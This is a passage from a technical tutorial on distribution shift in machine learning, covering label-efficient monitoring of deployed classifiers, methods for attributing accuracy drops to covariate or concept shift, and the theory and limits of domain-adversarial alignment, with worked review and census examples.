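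| Target data | Average confidence | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 points | 1.6 points | not tested |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 11.0 points | 7.1 points | not tested |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 34.9% | 24.4% | 3.6% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 30.9% | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| Questions about *New York Times* articles | 26.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
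| Questions about new Wikipedia articles | 26.0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another, MNLI | 0.6% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another, SNLI | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.9% |

Agreement did best on most of the tasks where it was tested. The confidence methods were at a disadvantage on question answering, because the paper had to adapt them to answers that are passages of text rather than classes. The low estimation errors on MNLI, the newspaper articles and the new Wikipedia articles are less impressive, because performance hardly fell on these and assuming no change would also have worked well.

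Without the line, the agreement between two models can be a poor estimate of accuracy. When Garg and colleagues used agreement alone on Amazon reviews, the estimate was off by 17.9 points. Their own threshold method did much worse on some image tasks than on the reviews. When the target contained kinds of animals or objects missing from the source, the method's average error was 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset.

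### Monitoring with a few labels

All these estimates depend on the inputs and the models' outputs, so none can distinguish two targets that differ only in their correct labels, such as the praise world and the complaint world in the thought experiment. They also estimate overall accuracy, which doesn't show the direction of the errors. Regularly labeling a sample of target data can both distinguish such targets and show the direction of the errors.

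In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many from another model to estimate a deployed model's error rate. Suppose a language model labels 1,500 reviews, and its labels differ from the classifier's on 8% of them. On 100 other reviews, chosen at random, the classifier's labels differ from the language model's on 9% and from human labels on 14%. The estimated error is 8 + (14 − 9) = 13%. This estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the language model is, but a more accurate one makes it more precise. Because the human labels come from current data, the method doesn't rely on error rates measured on a different model or domain.

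The system raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checking, since an ordinary test at the 0.05 level, run every day, would give about 18 false alarms a year.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the system received one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The system raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used only the human labels. In a test with increasingly noisy images, it raised the alarm about 160 steps after the error passed the limit, while a monitor that used no labels did not raise one.

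An error rate averaged since deployment responds slowly to change when the system is old. After 1,000 days at 10%, it would take another 1,000 days at 20% to raise the average to 15%. A team that needs to notice such an increase within weeks should also track the error rate over a recent period.

Past labels can show how far to trust an estimate made without labels. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, compare earlier estimates with the true values and use the differences to correct the next one. Suppose a shop's accuracy estimates for five past product types were 1, 3, 2, 6 and 3 points too high. The average is 3 points, and the variance is 2.8, of which sampling error accounts for, say, 0.8. If the estimate for a new product is 86% with a standard error of 1 point, the corrected estimate is

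86 − 3 ± 1.96 · √(1² + 2.0) ≈ 83 ± 3.4%

Without the correction, the interval would be 86 ± 2%. The wider interval is valid only if the method's error on the new product is similar in size to its errors on the earlier ones. When there are as few as five past cases, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation on random resamples of those cases to account for uncertainty in the correction.

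A monitoring routine for the review classifier could therefore have four parts:

1. Check the data for faults, such as empty or shortened reviews, and count the words that have no weight.
2. Test the inputs and outputs for a shift, and read the reviews that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target.
3. Estimate accuracy without labels, and compare past estimates with the true accuracy wherever labels later became available.
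4. Label a random sample of current reviews at regular intervals, and count false positives and false negatives separately.

In the example with "update", labelling 200 random reviews would reveal about 28 false positives and 9 false negatives. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The sample would include about 24 reviews with "update", enough to notice that most are complaints. But if a kind of review makes up only 1% of the total, the sample would contain about two of them, so the developer has to sample rare kinds separately. Those extra labels shouldn't count towards the overall error rate unless the developer weights them by how common each kind is.

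## Attributing lost accuracy to its causes with a few target labels

A labelled sample from the target shows how far accuracy has fallen, but the remedy depends on why it fell. If the target contains more of the kinds of reviews that the classifier already often misclassified in the source, the source labels are still correct, and giving those reviews more weight in training may help. If the rule relating reviews to labels has changed, reweighting only reinforces the old rule, so the developer needs new target labels or a new feature that accounts for the change. If the target contains reviews unlike any in the source, the developer needs labels for those reviews.

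The drop may also be due to chance. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a fixed order of checks for credit-scoring models. The validator first resamples the data to see whether chance could explain the drop, then adjusts for a changed mix of loan products, and then reweights for shifted inputs. Only the remaining drop counts as evidence against the model. Wang tested the procedure only on simulated data.

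### Comparing source and target on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into three parts. Let r_S(x) be the classifier's error rate on source reviews of kind x, and r_T(x) its error rate on target reviews of the same kind. Comparing the two shows whether a change in P(Y|X) has hurt the classifier, but only for kinds of review that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution of inputs:

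P_C(x) ∝ P_S(x) · P_T(x) / [P_S(x) + P_T(x)]

It is large where both domains have many reviews and zero where either has none. Writing E_S, E_C and E_T for averages over the source, shared and target inputs, the increase in error is

R_T − R_S = (E_C[r_S] − E_S[r_S]) + (E_C[r_T] − E_C[r_S]) + (E_T[r_T] − E_C[r_T])

The two averages over the shared inputs each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the parts always add up to the total. The first bracket changes only the inputs, from the source mix to the shared mix. The middle bracket keeps the shared mix and changes the rule. The last bracket changes the inputs again, from the shared mix to the target mix.

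Suppose a shop trained a classifier on last year's coffee machine reviews. Many of this year's machines come with an app, which last year's reviews never mention.

| Kind of review | Share last year | Share this year | Share of shared inputs | Error last year | Error this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 40% | 40% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| About the app | 0% | 30% | 0% | undefined | 45% |

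The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2 for plain reviews and 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2 for mixed ones, so each type makes up half of the shared inputs. The error rises from 13% to 29% in three steps.

| Inputs | Rule | Error | Increase | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | Last year's | 13% | | |
| Shared | Last year's | 15% | 2 points | More of the hard reviews |
| Shared | This year's | 20% | 5 points | Changed rule |
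| This year's | This year's | 29% | 9 points | Reviews rare or absent in the source |

Labelling reviews about the app would address the largest part of the lost accuracy. Reweighting last year's reviews could recover at most 2 points, and possibly none if mixed reviews are inherently hard to classify.

The 5 points measure the harm to this classifier, not the size of the change in the rule. If one word's new meaning caused errors and another's removed them, the two effects could cancel. The exact figures depend on the definition of the shared distribution. Taking the smaller of P_S(x) and P_T(x) instead would give increases of 3.4, 5.7 and 6.9 points. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions weren't very sensitive to this choice, but caution that the division between the two parts due to shifted inputs can be somewhat arbitrary.

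*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) gives a formal reason for restricting the comparison to shared inputs. A distribution determines P(Y|X) only for inputs that can occur under it. If the source never contains reviews about the app, any rule for labeling those reviews fits the source equally well, so their contribution to concept shift is arbitrary. The paper's own measure covers all the target inputs by pairing source inputs with nearby target inputs and comparing their labels. This measure is always well defined, but paired reviews may deserve different labels because their content differs, so it can be above zero even if the source and target follow the same rule.

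### Estimating the three parts

The calculation needs labelled reviews from both domains, but usually far fewer from the target than training a new classifier would:

1. Measure the classifier's error on held-out source reviews and on the labelled target reviews.
2. Train a domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a review comes from the target.
3. If the pool has equal numbers from both domains, weight each source review by π(x) and each target review by 1 − π(x). Otherwise, also divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the target's share of the pool.
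4. Calculate the weighted error in each domain and take the differences.

In the example, a balanced pool gives π = 1/3 for plain reviews, 1/2 for mixed ones and 1 for reviews about the app. Suppose the shop has 1,000 labelled reviews from last year and 200 from this year. Last year's 600 plain reviews include 30 errors and the 400 mixed ones include 100, so their weighted error is (30/3 + 100/2) / (600/3 + 400/2) = 15%. This year's 60 plain reviews include 3 errors and the 80 mixed ones include 28. The weights for this year are 2/3 for plain reviews, 1/2 for mixed ones and 0 for reviews about the app, so the weighted error is (2 + 14) / (40 + 40) = 20%.

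These weights are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, whereas an ordinary importance weight can reach 100 or more. Still, with 200 target labels, the 5 points attributed to the changed rule have a standard error of about 3.5 points even if the weights are exactly right, so chance could explain them. With 1,000 target labels, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. The 9 points attributed to rare or new reviews have a standard error of only 2.2 points with 200 labels.

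Text creates a further problem, because a domain classifier can tell two sets of reviews apart by words that have nothing to do with sentiment. Suppose "update" has become a complaint, but nearly all the reviews containing it also mention the new brand "Velora". Last year's reviews don't contain the brand name, so reviews that mention it get a weight of almost zero. The method then attributes their errors to new inputs, even though the meaning of "update" has changed.

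To avoid this, the developer can leave out the brand name when comparing the domains. Cai and colleagues' method can replace X with any summary Z of an example, such as a subset of the features or a network's internal representation. They use the internal representation to examine why an adaptation method failed on satellite images. If Z is the label, their method separates the effect of changed class proportions from that of changed wording within each class. It works for any measure that averages a loss over examples, so it doesn't work for F1, and it requires some overlap between source and target.

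### Three experiments with census data

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use US census records to predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew what the method should find. The table gives the three parts of the accuracy drop, in percentage points, with standard errors of at most 1.3 points.

| Training data | Target | More hard cases | Changed rule | Rare or new cases |
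|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 | All ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 | All ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The West Virginia model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed most of the drop to a change in the relationship between the features and employment. Cai and colleagues had withheld education from the model. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. A new model trained on West Virginia data with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

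In the second experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25, so the model had little basis for predicting whether older people work. The method attributed almost the entire drop in accuracy to people who were rare or absent in training. Training on more data from people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

The source data in the third experiment included some older people, but too few. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues point out that hard cases shared by both populations accounted for more of the drop than in the second experiment, and that this suggested reweighting. But rare cases still accounted for most of the drop, so a large figure in the last column doesn't always mean the developer has to collect new data. Reweighting can be enough if the source has some examples of the rare cases.

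### A missing variable can look like a changed rule

Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which variables the data contain. The educational difference between West Virginia and Maryland is covariate shift if education is one of the inputs. If education is missing, people with identical records have different chances of employment in the two states, which is concept shift.

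The same can happen with reviews. Suppose that among reviewers who call a coffee machine "small", 80% of those who live alone are satisfied, compared with 40% of the others. These rates don't change, but the share of these reviewers who live alone rises from 20% to 50%.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with "small" that are positive | 48% | 60% |
| Accuracy on them, household unknown | 52% | 40% |
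| Accuracy on them, household known | 64% | 70% |

Without household size as an input, the classifier's best label for these reviews last year was "negative", which is right for only 40% of this year's. With household size, it can label them positive for people living alone and negative for everyone else.

Adding household size works without training on target labels, because last year's reviews include both kinds of household. Without such overlap between source and target, a model can't learn a missing variable's effect from source labels.

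In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied them to Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points, mostly because the relation between inputs and labels was different there. Adding a census variable on how well a person speaks English reduced the drop to 2.1 points.

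Analysts can collect a missing variable only if they first suspect that it matters. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses language models to turn table rows into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). The text given to the model can include background information about the target, which may make up for some of the missing variables.

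### What a text representation leaves out

Variables can also be missing when the data are text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into an observed part, which a model's representation of the text captures, and an unobserved part. Unobserved variables may lie outside the text, such as characteristics of the person who wrote or labelled it. They may also be in the text but get lost when the model converts it into numbers.

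The usual adjustments correct only the observed part. The standard method that Lin and colleagues examine estimates the target loss as

E_S[α(h(x)) · (ℓ − g(h(x)))] + E_T[g(h(x))]

Here h(x) is the representation, ℓ is the loss on a labelled source example, g predicts that loss from the representation, and α is an importance weight based on the representation. The second term averages the predicted losses over the target, and the first corrects that average using g's errors on the source. This estimator is called doubly robust because only one of g and α has to be right, but both may be wrong if h(x) is missing a relevant variable.

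Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of sincere reviews and 60% of sarcastic ones, and the representation doesn't distinguish them. Sarcasm rises from 10% of reviews in the source to 30% in the target, but the distribution of the representation stays the same. All the weights are therefore 1, and the adjusted estimate equals the source error of 15%, although the true target error is 25%.

Lin and colleagues bound this kind of error:

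|error of the estimate| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Average squared error when g predicts the loss | 0.13 |
| ν² | Average squared importance weight | 1 |
| C_Y² | Share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain | 0.18 |
| C_D² | Relative increase in ν² if the weights included the omitted variables | 0.44 |
| ρ | Correlation between the omitted variables' effects on the loss and on the weights | 1 |

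Omitted variables cause a large error only if they affect the loss, differ in frequency between source and target, and do both for the same examples. In the example, the product is 1 × 0.42 × 0.67 × 0.36 × 1 ≈ 0.10, which matches the 10 points by which the estimate is too low.

The developer can measure σ and ν but not the other three factors, because those depend on variables the model doesn't have. Lin and colleagues suggest removing some known features, measuring how much the predictions and weights change, and using the size of those changes as a plausible strength for the missing variables. This assumes that the missing variables matter about as much as the removed features.

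Lin and colleagues tested the estimate on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using problems from the MATH collection of competition mathematics as the source. The targets were two altered versions of those problems from MATH-Perturb. One changes only surface details such as the numbers, while the other changes the reasoning required. The standard adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so when the reasoning had changed. Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training. Whether a model has memorized a solution is a variable that can't be determined from the problem's text.

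With target labels, a developer can estimate the strength of the omitted variables from the true loss. For the problems with changed reasoning, the estimated strength was lowest when the representation came from GPT-4.1 itself. Several older models gave weights close to 1 for nearly every problem, which means they barely distinguished the two sets.

Developers can also train a model to minimize the worst loss that the bound allows. On hate speech and emotion data, allowing for some effect of omitted variables improved performance on the target, but allowing for too much reduced it.

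### Dividing a drop among several shifts

A developer may want to know which inputs shifted, as well as how much of the drop is due to inputs in general. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's gain among its members, to divide the drop among the distributions that may have changed. It uses importance weights to calculate the loss for every combination of old and new distributions, then averages the effect of changing each distribution over all the orders in which the changes could be made.

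Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of plain reviews in both domains, but its error on mixed reviews is 20% in the source and 40% in the target. Mixed reviews make up 20% of the source data and 60% of the target data.

| What changes | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | |
| Only the mix of reviews | 14% | 6 points |
| Only the rule | 12% | 4 points |
| Both | 26% | 18 points |

Changing the mix adds 6 points of lost accuracy if it comes first and 14 if it comes after the rule, for an average of 10. Changing the rule adds 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes after the mix, for an average of 8. The two averages add up to the full 18-point loss. A distribution that hasn't changed gets zero, and one whose change raised accuracy gets a negative value.

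The developer has to specify a causal graph of which variables directly affect which others, because the same loss of accuracy can otherwise be attributed in several ways. If opinions cause the wording of reviews, the method divides the loss between P(Y) and P(X|Y), but if annotators label a finished text, it divides the loss between P(X) and P(Y|X). The method also assumes that the data include every variable in the graph and that source and target overlap. Each additional distribution doubles the number of combinations, so large graphs require approximations.

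Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested in the South. They removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift, and used only 250 patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in squared prediction error to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest improved performance in the South by 10.8%. Adding these patients worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients, with or without the original Midwestern data.

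### Finding the features and subgroups responsible

If the rule has changed, it helps to know which features it changed for. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose SGShift, which keeps the source model fixed and learns a correction from labelled target data. For the review classifier, it would be

target score = source score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₘxₘ

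with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values |δⱼ|. This penalty sets most corrections to exactly zero, so the remaining ones form a short list of features whose relation to the label seems to have changed. If "small" has a weight of +1.5 for phones and −1.5 for hotels, its correction should be close to −3.0, though the penalty pulls it towards zero.

If the correction has this form and only *a* of the *K* features have changed, the total squared error of the estimated corrections is at most on the order of *a* · ln *K* / *n*, where *n* is the number of target labels. Doubling a vocabulary from 5,000 to 10,000 words raises this bound by only 8%. However, the method can't correct a word that is missing from the labelled target sample.

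One version of SGShift adds an artificial copy of every feature. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but are related to the label only through them, so the method flags a feature as changed only if it clearly outperforms its copy. In simulations based on hospital costs, this version found more than half of the changed features with 100 target examples and over 85% with 500, at a false positive rate of 5%.

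On real medical data, correcting fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, while reweighting the inputs recovered at most 15%. Restoring performance this way doesn't prove that the corrected features caused the drop, because when features are correlated, a correction to one can compensate for a shift in another. The correction may also fix errors that the model already made on the source data. Another version of the method reduces this problem by separating errors common to both domains from those specific to the target. Lyu and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data.

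Accuracy can also fall much more in part of the data than it does on average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, which tests for such subgroups in two stages. The developer chooses the smallest subgroup size and the smallest drop in accuracy that matter. SHIFT first tests whether shifted inputs or a changed rule have caused at least that large a drop in any subgroup of at least that size. If so, it tests whether a shift in just a few variables could explain the drop.

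A model that predicts public health insurance coverage was 13.7 percentage points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska. Singh and colleagues used SHIFT to find a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and to identify demographic variables as a possible explanation. They then updated the model for only that subgroup, using only those variables. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining the model for everyone with all the variables gave 73.0%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

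In another case, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits in a model of hospital readmissions. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After correcting this difference, Singh and colleagues no longer found a significant drop from shifted inputs in any subgroup. SHIFT's second stage flags a variable when the test fails to reject it as an explanation, so a small sample can leave many variables flagged.

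### Which kind of shift dominates in practice

Liu and colleagues used Cai and colleagues' method to compare natural shifts in tabular data. They examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. A changed rule accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the share dominated by such changes as 80%.

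The next table shows some of their examples. The last column shows how closely target accuracy follows source accuracy across models with different algorithms and settings. A value of 1 means all the models lie on a straight line.

| Source and target | Drop in points | Share due to a changed rule | Fit to a line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
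| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the age shift artificially because shifted inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy in only one of their natural settings, the change from 2010 to 2017. When the rule relating inputs to labels had changed, a line fit the relationship between source and target accuracy poorly. Source accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of target accuracy in those cases, and estimates that rely on such a line are less reliable.

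They suggest that missing variables explain the pattern. For example, a table of age, occupation and education leaves out local wages and many other influences on income. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* covers 7,650 source-target pairs from three census datasets. It also finds that changed rules are more common in tables, while shifted inputs are more common in images. Shifted inputs explained most of the lost accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' results for tumour images from five hospitals, which fits this contrast. But the two large comparisons of tables rely heavily on the same US census data, so their percentages may not apply to tables in general.

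There is less evidence for text, and it is mixed. Liu and colleagues expect text to resemble images because the words usually contain most of the information needed for the label, unless the labels are very noisy. In Lin and colleagues' hate speech experiment, with Reddit as the source and the social network Gab as the target, only a small allowance for omitted variables helped. They note that the Reddit comments came from forums whose users probably resembled Gab's. A much larger allowance helped on emotion data, where source and target differed in what the writers intended to express.

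Different annotation guidelines can also change the rule a great deal, as they probably did in Öhman and Koufakou's emotion datasets. Where the labels come from may therefore matter more than whether the inputs are text. If annotators label reviews from the text alone and always follow the same guideline, the text contains most of what determines the label, and shifted inputs are the more likely problem. A classifier that predicts from a review whether the customer will return the product is closer to the census models, because a change in the shop's return policy can alter P(Y|X) even if the reviews stay the same.

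## Domain-invariant representations and the limits of alignment

Importance weighting changes only how much each review counts, while alignment changes how the model represents the reviews. The goal of alignment is a domain-invariant representation, which has the same distribution in the source and target domains. In a neural network, this representation is usually the output of a hidden layer, which the last layer uses to predict the label.

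The argument for alignment has two stated premises:

1. The representation makes source and target reviews indistinguishable.
2. A classifier that sees only this representation makes few errors on the source.
3. Therefore, it makes few errors on the target.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because Premise 1 guarantees only that the classifier predicts "positive" equally often in both domains, not that those predictions are right in the target. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that some single classifier using this representation would do well in both domains.

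### A bound on target error

Ben-David et al. turned the complete argument into a theorem. For any classifier h from a given class, such as all linear classifiers,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the class can achieve, so it measures how far the hidden premise is from being true. The distance between the domains is

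d(S, T) = 2 · max |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|

where the maximum is over all pairs of classifiers h and h′ in the class. It ignores differences that these classifiers can't detect. If two sets of reviews differ only in word order, for example, the distance for bag-of-words classifiers is zero.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error.

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)

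≤ R_T(h*) + P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(S, T)

≤ R_T(h*) + R_S(h*) + R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T)

When h is wrong about a target review, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Since the source and target errors of h* add up to λ, the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½ d + λ.

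If the source error is 10%, half the distance is 0.08 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 23%.

### Proxy A-distance

Finding the maximum over all pairs of classifiers is usually infeasible, so researchers train a domain classifier instead. If its error on held-out reviews is ε, with equal numbers from source and target, the proxy A-distance is

2(1 − 2ε)

| Accuracy of the domain classifier | ε | Proxy A-distance |
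|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 54% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Ben-David et al. note that this figure is a lower bound on d, because training may miss the best domain classifier and because d compares pairs of classifiers. Putting it into the theorem therefore gives no guarantee. They tested its practical value on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. More distant sources led to higher target error, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was no better than the error of a coin flip.

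The distance also doesn't measure λ. In the earlier example of coffee machine reviews, a domain classifier could use the harmless brand name "Velora" to guess the year with 70% accuracy, which gives a distance of 0.80. Using the harmful change in "update", it could reach only 51%, which gives a distance of 0.04. Unlabelled reviews aren't enough to estimate λ. Ben-David et al. assumed that it was negligible for product reviews, since one classifier could give high weights to all words of praise and low weights to words of complaint. They note that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

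Their theory also predicts when source data stop being useful. If a model has d parameters and the total mismatch (half the distance plus λ, with an allowance for sampling error) is A, then about d/A² labelled target examples are enough to make any amount of source data harmful. With 1,601 parameters and a mismatch of 0.715, that is about 3,130 target reviews. The exact number depends on the bound's constants, but their experiments also found that with enough target labels, training on those alone worked best.

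### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a network that tries to reduce the first two terms of the bound at the same time. It has three parts. A feature extractor turns each review into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses the list to predict sentiment, and a domain classifier uses it to tell source from target. Each round of training works as follows:

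1. Run labelled source reviews and unlabelled target reviews through the feature extractor.
2. Compute the sentiment loss L_y on the source reviews.
3. Compute the domain loss L_d on all the reviews.
4. Adjust the label predictor to reduce L_y, and the domain classifier to reduce L_d.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce L_y and *increase* L_d.

For a parameter θ of the feature extractor, the last step is

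θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − k · ∂L_d/∂θ)

where μ is the size of the step and k sets how much alignment matters. Suppose that raising θ slightly would increase the sentiment loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With k = 0.1, the bracket is 0.15, so training lowers θ and sentiment predictions improve. With k = 1, the bracket is −0.3, so training raises θ, accepting a worse sentiment loss to confuse the domain classifier.

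A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier makes this easy to program. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by a negative number. As a result, the domain classifier learns to tell the domains apart while the feature extractor learns to produce features that make this harder. Standard training software can train both together.

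The developer has to choose k without target labels. For the Amazon reviews, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier on the source, used it to label target reviews, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested it on held-out source reviews. They chose the settings that gave the second classifier the fewest errors.

The next table gives average accuracies over the twelve Amazon pairs, calculated from their results. Each method had 2,000 labelled source reviews. The plain network is the adversarial one without the domain classifier.

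| Input | Linear classifier | Plain network | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and two-word phrases | 76.0% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| Codes from a denoising autoencoder | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

With the original words as input, alignment raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. The largest gain was 2.2 points, when transferring from DVDs to electronics, and the largest loss was 1.4 points, from books to electronics. Ganin and colleagues put the probability that the adversarial network was better than the plain one at 87%, but that figure doesn't measure the size of the improvement. Replacing the words with the autoencoder's codes raised accuracy far more than alignment did.

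Those codes made the domains easier to tell apart than the original words did, as Chen and others had noticed in 2012. The bound allows this, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict the theory. When the distance is large, the theorem guarantees little, but the target error may still be low. Adversarial training on top of the codes reduced the distance and raised accuracy by another point.

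The gains were larger on images. When the source was computer-generated numbers and the target was house numbers photographed from the street, adversarial training closed nearly 80% of the gap between training on the source and training on target labels.

### How perfect alignment can reverse the labels

A representation that maps every review to the same number aligns the domains perfectly, but it violates premise 2 because no classifier could use it to predict sentiment. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which both premises hold and the conclusion is still false.

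Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Positive if the input is | above −½ | below 1½ |
| Alignment | add 1 | subtract 1 |
| Aligned inputs | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive if the aligned input is | above ½ | below ½ |

Before alignment, the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. After alignment, the two distributions are identical, but every input has opposite labels in source and target. Any classifier therefore misclassifies each input in exactly one domain, and its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier with a source error of 5% has a target error of 95%. The bound still holds, but it is useless because λ has risen to 1.

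Alignment can also create concept shift in review classification. Suppose half the phone reviews say "small phone" and are positive, while the other half say "large phone" and are negative. Half the hotel reviews say "small room" and are negative, while the other half say "large room" and are positive. A classifier that reads both words can get all four phrases right. But the nouns reveal the domain, so an aligned representation has to drop them, leaving "small" and "large", which indicate opposite sentiments in the two domains. P(Y|X) was the same in both domains for the full phrases, and differs only once alignment removes the nouns.

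Another representation would align the domains just as well without causing errors. In the example with numbers, replacing each target input x with 2 − x instead of x − 1 also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1, but puts the positive inputs above ½, as in the source. For reviews, this would mean matching "small phone" with "large room". Both alignments give zero source error and zero distance between the domains, so the adversarial training objective does not favor the correct one.

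Reverse validation doesn't detect the mistake either. With the harmful alignment, the first classifier gives every target input the wrong label. A second classifier trained on those labels with the same representation learns the source's rule, so its error on the source, which is the reverse validation error, is 0%.

A representation can also discard information that only the target needs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which plain training on the source beats learning an invariant representation, and notes that a representation may suit the source better than the target. In reviews of kitchen products, words such as "leaking" and "chipped" indicate both the domain and a complaint. An extractor that ignores these words makes kitchen reviews look more like book reviews but loses much of the information needed to recognize complaints.

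### Unequal class shares

Alignment can fail even if no word changes its meaning. Suppose 50% of source reviews and 90% of target reviews are positive. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses it labels the same share p of reviews positive in both domains. Its source error is then at least |p − 0.5| and its target error at least |0.9 − p|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4 for any p.

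A classifier with no source errors has p = 0.5, so it gets at least 40% of target reviews wrong. Its errors are also biased toward the negative class, because for every 100 target reviews, it mislabels 40 more positive reviews than negative ones. Without alignment, the same change in class shares might do little harm. The classifier in the earlier label shift example, which recognized 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones, was 89% accurate after this shift.

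The correct labels are correlated with the domain. Guessing "target" for every positive review and "source" for every negative one would be correct 70% of the time. To push the domain classifier down to 50% accuracy, training has to remove information about sentiment.

Partial alignment weakens the limit. If the domain classifier is the best possible one and at least as flexible as the label predictor, the shares of reviews labelled positive can differ by at most half the distance, so

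R_S + R_T ≥ 0.4 − ½ · (proxy A-distance)

With a domain classifier that is 54% accurate, the errors add up to at least 0.32. At 70%, the lower limit is zero.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1:

R_S + R_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

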